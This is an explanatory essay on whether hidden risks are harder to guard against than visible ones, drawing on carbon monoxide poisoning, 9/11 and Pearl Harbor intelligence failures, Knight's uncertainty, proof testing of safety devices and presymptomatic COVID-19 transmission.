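# Are hidden or poorly understood risks harder to guard against than visible ones?

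## What counts as a hidden risk

A hidden risk is a danger that the people who would have to guard against it have not detected, have misread, have never imagined, know about but do not understand, or cannot see because someone conceals it from them. A visible risk is one whose existence, mechanism and rough size those people already know. Engineers, epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and historians of disaster have all had reason to ask whether hidden risks are harder to guard against. The answer is not obvious, because people also fail to act on dangers they can see.

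A kitchen fire gives off light, heat and smoke, so anyone awake in the house knows within seconds what it is. A faulty boiler in the cellar can give off carbon monoxide, a gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely. *Global, regional, and national mortality due to unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning, 2000–2021* describes the gas as undetectable to the human senses because it has no smell, colour or taste. It can cause headache, dizziness and perhaps vomiting, symptoms that people often describe as "flu-like", according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics*, a fact sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency. CBS News (2026), citing the CDC, reports that more than 400 people in the United States die each year from unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning.

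Fire and carbon monoxide differ mainly in what information reaches the occupants and when. They are harder to separate physically, since fires also produce carbon monoxide, and cheap protection exists against both. *Analysis of hospital admissions due to accidental non-fire-related carbon monoxide poisoning*, a study of English hospital data, describes poisoning that does not come from a fire as almost entirely preventable through correct installation, maintenance and detectors. A working detector stops the gas from being a hidden risk by alerting the occupants, without changing the gas itself.

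### Five kinds of hiddenness

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone knows of it. It is undetected when it is present and nobody has observed any trace of it. Fatigue cracks in the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, were undetected in the early 1950s. Engineers knew that metal weakens under repeated stress, but no inspection caught the cracks before aircraft broke up in flight. Unrecognised carbon monoxide poisoning can be a borderline case. *Screening patients for unintentional carbon monoxide exposure in the Emergency Department* gives estimates that it affects between 0.1 and 7.1 per cent of people who come to emergency departments. When a nurse records such a patient's headache, someone has observed a trace of the hazard, but nobody has connected it to the gas.

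That patient's case is already close to a misread hazard, meaning one whose traces people have observed but misunderstood. The standard example is Pearl Harbor, before which American officials had intercepts pointing to Japanese interest in Hawaii but expected the attack in Southeast Asia. A more ordinary example is carbon monoxide poisoning. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* (Fucili and Brauzzi, 2022) cites studies that found diagnostic errors in about 30 per cent of cases, and reports that awareness campaigns cut the figure to 5 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, much of the misreading came from what doctors expected to see, and changing those expectations was enough to correct it.

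It is sometimes hard to say whether a warning was misread. In August 1998 American intelligence received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but nobody could corroborate it. Richard Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, later testified to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, that there had been tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. Setting aside one unconfirmed report among so many may look like a mistake only in hindsight.

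An unimagined hazard is a kind of harm that no one responsible for preventing it has thought of, so no one looks for it. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants since the 1930s when, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that the compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Suicide hijacking does not quite fit this category, though it is often put there, because analysts had considered it before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported that in August 1999 the security intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios for an attack by Osama bin Laden's network. The analysts judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

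A hazard is concealed when someone deliberately hides it. Al Qaeda formed in 1988, yet the 9/11 Commission found no document from the intelligence community that described the organisation before 1999. Its part in a 1992 attack on a hotel in Yemen and the 1993 shooting down of US Army helicopters in Somalia came to light only in 1996 and 1997. But concealment can be partial. In August 2001, the morning briefing for the highest US officials included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US", so they could see his intention even though the plan was still hidden.

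Lastly, a hazard is poorly understood when people know that it exists but do not know its mechanism, size or likelihood. AIDS was poorly understood between 1981, when American doctors first reported the illness, and 1983, when researchers isolated the virus. Carbon monoxide is again a borderline case, this time at the national level. Its mechanism is well understood, but the official estimate for England of 40 deaths, 200 hospital admissions and 4,000 emergency consultations a year may be too low, because doctors misdiagnose the poisoning and death certificates omit it. Whether the risk counts as visible depends on how accurate a "rough size" has to be.

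A single hazard can move between these kinds in a few days. The leaking boiler is undetected on Monday, its effects are misread as flu on Tuesday, and the leak becomes visible on Wednesday when an engineer tests for it with a meter.

### Hidden from whom

A danger is always hidden from particular people. In the boiler example, the engineer can detect it with a meter, but the family upstairs cannot. In a factory, workers may know about a cough that the regulator never hears about, while a scientist has exposure data but has never met the workers. Asbestos companies had medical evidence that the people handling the material lacked.

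The September 2001 attackers knew what they intended, but awareness of the risk varied among American institutions. The FAA's analysts had listed suicide hijacking as a possibility. NORAD, the military command responsible for North American air defence, was designing exercises against aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed that the planes would come from overseas, which would leave time to intercept them. They rejected a proposed exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, calling it unrealistic and a distraction from the main scenario, a war in Korea. The CIA wrote no analysis of hijacking scenarios. A trial attorney at the Justice Department had studied the legal problems of shooting down an airliner, apparently on his own initiative. As far as the 9/11 Commission could determine, no American polling organisation considered terrorism prominent enough to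 ask about it in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

Whether a danger was hidden therefore depends on whose knowledge we mean. The people who matter for guarding against it are those with the power to act, and they may not know about a danger that is common knowledge elsewhere in the same organization. If nobody knows about the danger, somebody has to do research. If only people without the power to act know, the information has to reach those who have it, which costs less than research but, judging by this episode, is not much easier.

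### Rumsfeld's classification

The best-known vocabulary for this comes from Donald Rumsfeld, who used it as US defence secretary at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A journalist had asked about reports of no direct link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld's memoir, *Known and Unknown*, explains what he meant by his reply. Known knowns are facts we hold with certainty, such as that gravity makes objects fall. Known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we know about, such as the extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and we may be able to fill them by asking the right questions. Unknown unknowns are gaps "that we don't know exist", and he thought genuine surprises tend to come from these.

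Defence contractors and officials had already used the phrases in the late 1960s, and Rumsfeld says he heard a variant from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried that when some intelligence briefers had no information about an activity, they inferred that it was not happening. The warning against this inference is the most useful part of the idea. It also applies to the house, because carbon monoxide has no smell, so a family that smells nothing can't conclude that the gas is absent.

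Rumsfeld's own example shows the weakness of his scheme. He calls the attacks of September 2001 perhaps "the most horrific single unknown unknown America has experienced", but that description is hard to reconcile with the FAA's list of scenarios. In *Donald Rumsfeld Revealed*, the journalist Mark Danner (2014) cites a moment in Errol Morris's documentary about Rumsfeld when Morris asks whether a surprise attack was a failure of imagination or a failure to look at the available intelligence. Danner regards the whole scheme as a way of excusing oneself. Whether or not he is right about the motive, the scheme has a logical gap. Rumsfeld's "we" covers analysts, planners and cabinet members alike, so a danger that no one had conceived of and a danger described in a memo no minister read both count as unknown unknowns. The scheme also has no separate category for misread evidence, and it does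 not distinguish an opponent who hides from a natural process that is merely out of sight.

Rumsfeld named three of the four combinations of "known" and "unknown". The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows*, adds the fourth, "unknown knowns", meaning disavowed beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about. His example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which the Red Cross had repeatedly reported to the Pentagon, where officials ignored the reports. Others use the phrase differently. In Morris's film, Rumsfeld first applies it to things you think you know but don't, and later to things you know without knowing that you do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses it for blind spots in assessors' methods. The term has so many meanings that it is best avoided, but Abu Ghraib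 still illustrates a real type of case, in which information reaches the responsible office and officials don't act on it.

### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserves "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion do, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour. Fire insurance turns losses on buildings into a fixed cost in the same way. With true uncertainty, the situation is too close to unique to belong to such a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. He accepts that the difference is one of degree, with "all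 gradations" between the extremes.

In the chapter on the *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Knight wrote that for losses to become a predictable cost in this way, someone must know all the alternative possibilities and be able to ascertain the probability of each. A hidden risk can fail the second condition because it is poorly understood and has no reliable odds, or the first because nobody has imagined it. Knight gave unimagined events a single sentence, on occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by anyone that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

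The economist Richard Langlois (2019) argues that Knight and like-minded writers, by refusing to treat probability as subjective, left room to confuse uncertainty within a framework with ignorance of the framework itself. Townsend and colleagues (2024) read Knight more generously and take his "true uncertainty" to concern what is possible at all. The distinction matters for forecasting. *Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial built around an insurance model of unprecedented changes in liability claims, defends ordinary Bayesian methods, which start from a subjective probability and revise it on evidence, as adequate for forecasting under Knightian uncertainty. It makes one exception, for cases where the sample space (the list of possible outcomes) is missing an entry, which is a much worse problem for a forecaster than not knowing the odds.

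Even so, Knight's distinction is different from the one between visible and hidden dangers. An insurer can price both dangers in the house because victims of each are counted every year, but that count does not help the sleeping family. The count is also less accurate when a danger is hidden, as the English figures show. And the maker's estimate of breakage does not change how Knight's bottles break, whereas a plotter who learns what the guards expect will do something else.

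### Where guarding fails

Each kind of hiddenness obstructs a different part of guarding against a danger. People have to notice the danger, understand it, decide to do something, do it, and check that it worked. The 9/11 Commission described a similar sequence in the methods that intelligence agencies had developed against surprise attack: think about how an attack might come, identify the telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences or at least arrange an earlier warning. This sequence starts a step earlier, with imagination, because the attacks people imagine determine which signs they look for.

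| Kind | Where guarding first fails | What else suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | Notice | Nothing, once an instrument or inspection finds it |
| Unimagined | Before notice: no one chooses a sign to look for | Every later step |
| Misread | Understand | Decide, because the wrong explanation seems sufficient |
| Concealed | Notice | Check, because the other party adapts |
| Poorly understood | Understand | Decide and check, because no one knows how much protection is enough |

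The later steps can fail even when the risk is visible. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could scramble fighters but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for doing so. Everyone in the room understood the danger, but the exercise ended without a clear resolution. It therefore helps to separate the noticing delay from the acting delay. The noticing delay runs from the moment a hazard arises until those who could act recognise it. The acting delay runs from that recognition until effective protection is in place.

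Not all protection requires every step. A carbon monoxide detector is a specific protection against one identified threat, and people buy one because they have heard of the gas. A permanent air vent is more general. It dilutes carbon monoxide, solvent fumes and gases the builder never considered, though it does not protect against other dangers such as fire. Knight mentions an even more general protection, the "diffusion" of losses. A loss of a thousand dollars to each of a hundred people does less damage than a loss of a hundred thousand dollars to one person, whatever the cause.

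For specific protection, a little arithmetic shows where the disagreement must lie. Let $n$, $u$, $d$, $a$ and $c$ be the chances of getting through the five steps in time, each given success at the one before. The chance that guarding succeeds is then

$$G = n \times u \times d \times a \times c.$$

For a visible risk, $n$ and $u$ are close to 1. If the other three factors were the same for both kinds of risk, $G$ could never be higher for a hidden risk and would usually be lower. But those factors can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that authorities decide to act on a familiar danger 3 times in 10, and that action and checking together succeed 8 times in 10. Then $G$ is 0.24. Suppose also that they notice a hidden danger in time 4 times in 10 and understand it in 8 of 10 of those cases, but that the shock of discovery then leads them to decide to act 9 times in 10. With the same success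 afterwards, $G$ is 0.23. Anyone who denies that hidden risks are harder to guard against has to argue either that visible risks tend to have a low $d$ or $a$, or that good protection does not require $n$ and $u$.

The comparison is fair only if the two dangers are equally likely and equally severe. Hidden risks are often also rare or new, and either fact could explain weak defences, because people spend little on rare events and have had no time to build protection against new ones. The house example does not meet this condition as it stands. Kitchen fires and boiler leaks are not equally common, so their death counts would not show whether the hidden danger is harder to guard against. Likelihood here means the estimate a well-informed outsider would give, because the people on guard have no estimate for something they never imagined. Severity means the harm that would follow if nobody did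 anything. If a danger grows worse because people find it late, that extra harm is an effect of its being hidden and should be counted in the result.

One view is that hidden risks are harder to guard against because nobody can aim a defence at something they have not noticed or do not understand. Another is that neglect of visible risks is the larger problem, because people know plenty about them but fail to decide and act. A third is that the difference matters less than it seems, because good protection need not depend on knowing the threat.

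## Why late detection makes a danger harder to control

History has few pairs of dangers that are equally likely and equally severe and differ only in how soon someone detects them. But engineers who maintain safety devices routinely encounter such pairs, and epidemiologists can create them in a model by changing when a disease's symptoms appear and keeping everything else about the disease the same.

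### Safety devices that fail silently

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, opens with the example of a storage tank whose control system regulates how fast it fills. If a valve in that system sticks open, a separate safety device should detect the rising level and shut off the flow. Because the safety device has nothing to do during normal operation, it can be broken for months, and nobody will know until the level gets too high.

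Most modern safety devices run automatic checks on themselves, and these catch many dangerous faults almost immediately, so that a repair can begin. The checks miss other faults, which stay hidden until a technician does a proof test, a scheduled check that often happens once a year. Both kinds of fault leave the device equally useless, so the two can be compared fairly.

The usual measure of such a device is the average probability that it is dead when an emergency comes. Let $\lambda$ be the number of hidden faults per hour and $T$ the number of hours between proof tests. Suppose that the device works perfectly just after a test. The chance that it has failed by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to $\lambda t$ as long as faults are rare. Averaging over the whole interval gives

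$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A simpler argument gives the same result. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it occurs halfway through, and the device is then down for the remaining $T/2$. For a self-announcing fault, the downtime is just the repair time $r$, and the average probability that the device is down is $\lambda r$.

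Suppose that each kind of fault occurs once per million hours. With yearly tests, 8,760 hours apart, the probability that a hidden fault has left the device dead in an emergency is 0.0044, or about one in 230. With an eight-hour repair, the probability for a self-announcing fault is 0.000008, or one in 125,000. The hidden fault is worse by a factor of about 550. This ratio doesn't depend on the fault rate, because it equals half the test interval divided by the repair time, or 4,380 hours over 8. The entire difference arises because the hidden fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months. People choose the test schedule, and monthly tests would reduce the ratio to about 46.

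Real devices suffer both kinds of fault. Liu and Rausand (2015), in *Proof-testing strategies induced by dangerous detected failures of safety-instrumented systems*, simulated ten years of a device's operation a million times. They made immediately detected faults ten times as frequent as hidden ones, with an eight-hour repair and yearly tests. The immediately detected faults still accounted for only about 2 per cent of the device's downtime.

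Liu and Rausand add that operators who know a device is down can take precautions, and in most cases they stop the process until it is repaired. When the fault is hidden, they go on believing that the device protects them. An hour of hidden failure is therefore usually more dangerous than an hour of known failure. The probabilities leave this out, so the factor of 550 understates the difference wherever people act on the warning.

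Hidden faults turn up so seldom that people learn little about them from experience. For a device with two hidden faults per million hours, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass before one reveals a fault. A technician could test one such device every year of a career without ever seeing it fail, and might reasonably start to doubt the test's purpose. A plant with 25 of them would find a fault about every two years.

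Visible faults can help technicians find hidden ones. A technician who comes to repair a visible fault can run the full proof test during the same visit. In simulations by Liu and Rausand, doing so cut the downtime from hidden faults by about 6 per cent. When they made visible faults ten times as frequent, the reduction was about 39 per cent, because technicians tested for hidden faults more often.

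### Faults that the tests miss

So far we have assumed that proof tests find every fault, but real ones often don't. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) lists ordinary reasons: technicians do not test under normal operating conditions, look for blockages in the small pipes that carry pressure to the sensor, or check that a valve closes fully. A complete test can also be impractical, because it may require deliberately upsetting the process, which can itself be dangerous (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016, *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*). The faults that testing misses stay hidden until someone overhauls or replaces the device, typically after 15 to 20 years. In the worst case they last as long as the plant, which may be 30 or 40 years.

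If the regular test finds a share $p$ of hidden faults, and the rest persist until replacement after a lifetime $L$, the average probability becomes

$$p\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} + (1-p)\,\frac{\lambda L}{2}.$$

If the same device, with one hidden fault per million hours, has a 20-year life and its yearly tests can find only 70 per cent of faults, the detectable faults contribute 0.003 to the average probability that it won't work when needed, and the others contribute 0.026. The total is about 0.029, nearly seven times the figure for perfect tests, and some 90 per cent of it comes from the 30 per cent of faults that the tests can't find.

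The difference is large enough to change how engineers classify the device. The international standard for the process industry sorts safety functions into four levels by their average probability of failure. In the table that Green and Bell reproduce, 0.0044 falls in the second level and 0.029 in the first, which is the least reliable. In both cases, the plant's records would show a test passed every year.

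In this example, testing twice a year instead of once would lower the total only from 0.029 to 0.028, because the tests would find the same faults sooner but still miss the others. A yearly test that found 90 per cent of faults would lower it to 0.013. Once inspections are reasonably frequent, how long a danger stays hidden depends much more on what they can reveal than on how often they happen.

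All these figures are only as reliable as the rates and intervals they assume. The seventy per cent figure is an illustration. Gabriel and colleagues report that manufacturers seldom supply data on how much their recommended tests reveal, especially for valves. An operator may therefore not know what share of faults the tests reveal, and most of the calculation depends on that share.

Manufacturers have a cruder way of taking detection into account. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team of experts lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores and deal first with the failures that have the highest results. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, summarise the objections to this method: it treats the three factors as equally important without justification,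 the tables that define the scores are arbitrary, and the scores only rank failures in order, so their product does not measure anything. On the car industry's frequency scale, going from 9 to 10 doubles the probability of failure, while going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by ten. The formula $\lambda T/2$ also combines frequency with a measure of detection, but it multiplies a rate by a time, which gives a probability.

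### Infections that spread before symptoms

A hidden fault in a safety device does no harm until an emergency, but an infected person who feels well can already be passing the infection on, so each day of delay in detection allows further spread. Before there is a vaccine or treatment, public health authorities have two basic measures, both of which begin with somebody recognising symptoms. They can isolate people who are ill, and trace and quarantine their contacts.

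Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when these measures are enough. They wrote the year after SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, had killed at least 800 people and been contained. Their model has two main quantities. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. The other, $\theta$, is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never develop any.

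The central formula takes only a few steps. Without any control, each person infects $R_0\theta$ others while showing no symptoms and $R_0(1-\theta)$ others afterwards. Isolation can prevent only the infections that would happen after symptoms. If it prevents a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those, the new reproduction number is

$$R = R_0\theta + (1-\varepsilon)R_0(1-\theta) = R_0\,[1 - \varepsilon(1-\theta)].$$

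If isolation is perfect ($\varepsilon = 1$), the formula reduces to $R_0\theta$, and the outbreak shrinks only if $\theta$ is below $1/R_0$. Isolating the sick can therefore stop an epidemic only if the average infected person infects fewer than one other before falling ill. Better hospitals or compliance cannot change that limit, because those infections happen before isolation begins.

A calculation can isolate the effect of transmission without symptoms, which historical outbreaks rarely allow. Suppose two diseases each have an $R_0$ of 3, and isolation prevents 90 per cent of transmission after symptoms appear. If 10 per cent of transmission occurs without symptoms, $R$ falls to 0.57 and the outbreak dies out. If 50 per cent does, $R$ falls only to 1.65 and the outbreak keeps growing. Even perfect isolation of people with symptoms would leave it at 1.5.

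Fraser and colleagues drew estimates for four real infections from published studies. The last column below is $1/\theta$, the highest $R_0$ at which perfect and immediate isolation alone could work.

| Infection | $R_0$ | $\theta$ | Isolation alone could work if $R_0$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong, with a wider range of 1 to 7 from several epidemics | Under 11% | At least 9 |
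| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | No more than 21 | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | 80 to 100% | 1 to 1.25 |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control. The amount of virus in patients peaked 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before they became most infectious. Investigators had also confirmed no case of transmission from a person without symptoms. Isolation alone might not control smallpox at the top of the range, but Fraser and colleagues predicted that adding effective contact tracing would. Influenza, the disease for which the UK had mainly planned before 2020, looked very difficult to control even with 90 per cent of cases isolated and their contacts traced.

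SARS and HIV are the most useful pair to compare because Fraser and colleagues class both as only moderately transmissible. They predicted that self-isolation and contact tracing of AIDS patients would have done little against the early spread of HIV, since most transmission happened long before the infected person became ill. They did not model tracing from a patient back to the person who infected them, which they thought might matter for HIV. The two diseases also differ in how they spread and how fast, so their histories alone can't show how much $\theta$ contributed. The formula shows only that an infection as transmissible as SARS would escape isolation if it had HIV's value of $\theta$.

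Some of the inputs rest on little evidence. The upper limit for influenza comes from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and part of the estimate of its $\theta$ goes back to an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. The model also assumes that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else and, as a best case, that people go into isolation the moment they fall ill. These weaknesses affect where each disease falls in the table more than they affect the condition $\theta < 1/R_0$, which is almost just arithmetic.

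### What COVID-19 added

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the same idea, with a virus, SARS-CoV-2, closely related to the one that caused SARS. In a CDC modelling study, *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) estimated that 59 per cent of all transmission came from people without symptoms, with 35 per cent from people who later fell ill and 24 per cent from people who never did. With $\theta$ at 59 per cent, perfect isolation of the sick could stop the virus only if $R_0$ were below 1.7.

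The 59 per cent depends partly on the assumption that people who never develop symptoms are 75 per cent as infectious as those who do. Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, reviewed studies published up to July 2021 and found that contacts of people who never had symptoms caught the virus about a third as often as contacts of people who did. If that ratio replaces the 75 per cent, the total in the CDC model falls from 59 to about 53 per cent. The limit on $R_0$ rises only to 1.9, so the conclusion still holds.

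Most of the 13 modelling studies in the same review estimated that people who had not yet fallen ill accounted for more than 40 per cent of transmission, but one put the share below 1 per cent. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues thought most of these models had limited credibility because they lacked outside validation. The reviewers also had little evidence on later variants or vaccinated people.

*The contribution of pre-symptomatic infection to the transmission dynamics of COVID-2019* gives a lower estimate, based on data from Shenzhen, China, of 12 to 28 per cent for the share of transmission that occurred before symptoms when nobody was actively searching for cases. Even at 28 per cent, immediate and perfect isolation at the onset of symptoms could in principle control a virus with an $R_0$ of up to 3.6, ignoring people who never fall ill. But isolation on the day of onset is unlikely, according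 to the study. If these lower figures are right, the failure to contain COVID-19 would be due more to slow action after symptoms and less to late detection.

The share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, $\theta$, also changes when authorities respond. In Shenzhen, active searching got people into isolation sooner and prevented many of the infections they would have caused after their symptoms began. The share then rose to between 21 and 46 per cent, although total transmission fell. In a recent review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues warn that a rising $\theta$ during an outbreak may therefore be a sign that isolation is working. The formula should use values from before any control measures.

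Contact tracing in Taiwan gives evidence that depends less on a model. Cheng, Jian and colleagues (2020), in *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan*, followed 2,761 close contacts of 100 confirmed patients. Contacts first exposed within five days of the patient's first symptoms were more likely to fall ill than those first exposed later. By the time a patient had been ill for a week and seen a doctor, much of the danger to others had passed. Cheng and colleagues concluded that isolating patients with symptoms might not be enough.

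*Efficacy and effectiveness of case isolation and quarantine during a growing phase* compares two groups of COVID-19 cases in Helsinki in the autumn of 2020. About a third of the cases were people whom contact tracers had already identified as exposed and put in quarantine, on average 0.8 days before their symptoms began. The other two thirds were detected through symptoms and isolated themselves on average 2.6 days after onset. Being separated from others 3.4 days earlier doubled the estimated reduction in infectiousness, from a quarter to a half. The delays came from records, but the reductions came from a calculation that assumed about half of transmission would normally happen before symptoms.

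Thompson and colleagues regard transmission without symptoms as a key reason why SARS-CoV-2 still circulates while the SARS epidemic ended. They call $R_0$ and $\theta$ a useful rule of thumb but list many factors the two numbers omit. A disease that spreads quickly leaves contact tracers little time. Severe or distinctive symptoms make cases easier to find, and frightened people follow advice more readily. People who would lose their wages in quarantine may not comply, and an outbreak that is controllable in a rich country may not be in a poor one. Several of these factors would make an outbreak harder to control even if every infection were visible from the start.

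### Slow action on a visible danger

The factor of 550 for the safety device depends on the eight-hour repair. If a fault sets off an alarm but the plant keeps the process running for six months without repairing the fault, the dead time is $T/2$ and the probability is $\lambda T/2$, the same as for a hidden fault found at a yearly test.

Repairs can take a long time for good reasons. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve deep in an undersea well. Technicians test the valve every six months, and repairing it takes a month because the operator has to hire a rig. The time the valve is known to be out of service adds 0.0058 to its average probability of failure, about a third of what hidden faults contribute.

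In another of their examples, the known fault is far worse than the hidden one. Two devices protect the same process, and either is enough alone, so hidden faults matter only if both devices fail between yearly tests. If each device develops one fault per million hours, the probability of that is about 0.000026. Now suppose a test finds a fault in one device, and the maintenance crew disconnects both for a month to repair it while the process keeps running. This known dead time contributes 0.0015, or 57 times as much. That figure depends on how the crew and the operator respond to the fault. It drops to 0.000037 if the crew isolates only the broken device, and to zero if the operator stops the process.

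Delay after recognition matters in the same way in an epidemic. Fraser and colleagues show that a delay between falling ill and going into isolation can be included in $\theta$, which then covers all transmission that would occur before isolation. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, delays before hospital admission shortened as the authorities urged people to come forward, but delays of two days or more persisted. Infections passed on during those days count in the formula just as much as infections passed on before symptoms appear.

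A delay in detecting a danger can also leave less room for delay in responding to it. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch model in which 40 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms. Physical distancing alone left the reproduction number at 1.2, and perfect tracing without delay brought it down to 0.8. If people waited two days for a test, tracers had to reach their contacts within one more day, or reach at least 80 per cent of them, to keep the number below 1. If they waited three days or more, even instant and complete tracing could not keep it below 1.

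Sometimes policy causes the delay. Early in the pandemic, Japan's government advised people with mild symptoms and no known exposure to wait four days before consulting a public health centre or a doctor, according to *High Probability of Long Diagnostic Delay in Coronavirus Disease 2019 Cases*. These people already knew they were ill and suspected the cause.

Other measures do not depend on symptoms. Tracers find people through their contacts, whether or not they feel unwell, as *To trace or not to trace* emphasises. Mass testing finds some infected people who have no symptoms. Masks, distancing and limits on gatherings work without anyone knowing who is infected. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* models bird flu among farm workers and shows that even partial tracing can help a good deal when a virus spreads poorly. With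 an $R_0$ of 1.1, and with 40 per cent of infections lacking symptoms, tracing 40 per cent of contacts and isolating those with symptoms cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10. Tracing and isolation worked less well as the share of infections without symptoms rose.

A high $\theta$ takes away the least burdensome way of controlling an epidemic, though it does not make control impossible. Thompson and colleagues note that measures for the whole population often burden society heavily because they apply to everyone, including the great majority who are not infected. Masks and distancing make up for not knowing which people are infected, but they do not help while the disease goes unnoticed, because authorities will not impose them until they know there is an epidemic.

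### Adding the two delays

Both fields suggest a simple way to keep account of a danger:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{noticing delay} + \text{acting delay}.$$

Exposure, the time a danger goes without effective protection, equals the delay in noticing the danger plus the delay in acting on it. This equation is true by definition, but it lets us compare hidden dangers with neglected ones. For a hidden fault in the safety device, exposure averages 4,380 hours before anyone notices plus 8 hours of repair. If the fault is obvious at once and engineers repair it promptly, exposure is 8 hours. If they ignore it for six months instead, exposure is about 4,380 hours, all of it delay in acting.

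The same calculation applies to an infected person. The model by Johansson and colleagues uses a median of about five days from infection to symptoms. On that assumption, someone in Helsinki whose case was found through symptoms spent roughly seven and a half days in the community after infection, while someone already in quarantine when their case was found had spent about four. About five of the seven and a half days passed before symptoms appeared, so faster isolation after onset could have removed only a third of that time.

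Delays of equal length do not always cause equal harm. Emergencies are about as likely in one week as in the next, so each hour that the safety device is out of service adds about the same risk. But an epidemic grows during the delay. Fraser and colleagues give its doubling time as roughly $\ln(2)\,T_g/(R_0-1)$, where $T_g$ is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. With an $R_0$ of 2 and a $T_g$ of five days, cases double about every three and a half days, so a week's delay means about four times as many cases, whether the week is lost in detecting the outbreak or in responding to it.

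However, people can do more during a delay in acting than during a delay in noticing. Once they know about a danger, they can stop the process, keep away from the sick or at least warn others while they prepare something better. If the two delays are equally long, the hidden danger is therefore likely to be worse, provided that people use the delay in acting this way. The equation also leaves out protection that was already in place. For example, a second valve that closes when the first one fails prevents the tank from overflowing even if nobody has noticed the fault.

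## Why unfamiliar threats are misread

A technician who finds a safety valve stuck open knows at once what is wrong, but intelligence analysts can have evidence of a danger for weeks without recognising the danger, because they lack the idea that would explain the evidence. The delay in noticing the danger then continues after the evidence has arrived, and collecting more may not shorten it. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 shows how this can happen.

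### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) reconstructs what American officials knew in the months before the attack. Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the American research organisation RAND, concluded that the United States had never had such a complete picture of an enemy. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996) summarises the sources she found. Codebreakers were reading Japan's top-priority diplomatic messages and had some success with the codes of its agents in American cities and ports. Naval leaders had analyses of Japanese military radio traffic. The embassy in Tokyo sent expert political and economic reports, British intelligence supplied more, and American newspaper correspondents predicted Japanese politics accurately. Officials lacked the date, a list of targets,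 and a sound estimate of how desperate and daring Japan's leaders were.

Wohlstetter's later article, *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), defines a signal as a piece of evidence that points to an opponent's action, and noise as the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. There was plenty of noise in 1941. Some reports pointed to a Japanese attack on Siberia. Others concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network. Earlier alerts had proved false, and officers in Hawaii were watching for sabotage more than for an attack. Japan hid some signals and planted misleading ones. Several agencies each held part of the evidence, and secrecy rules kept some of it from people who could have used it.

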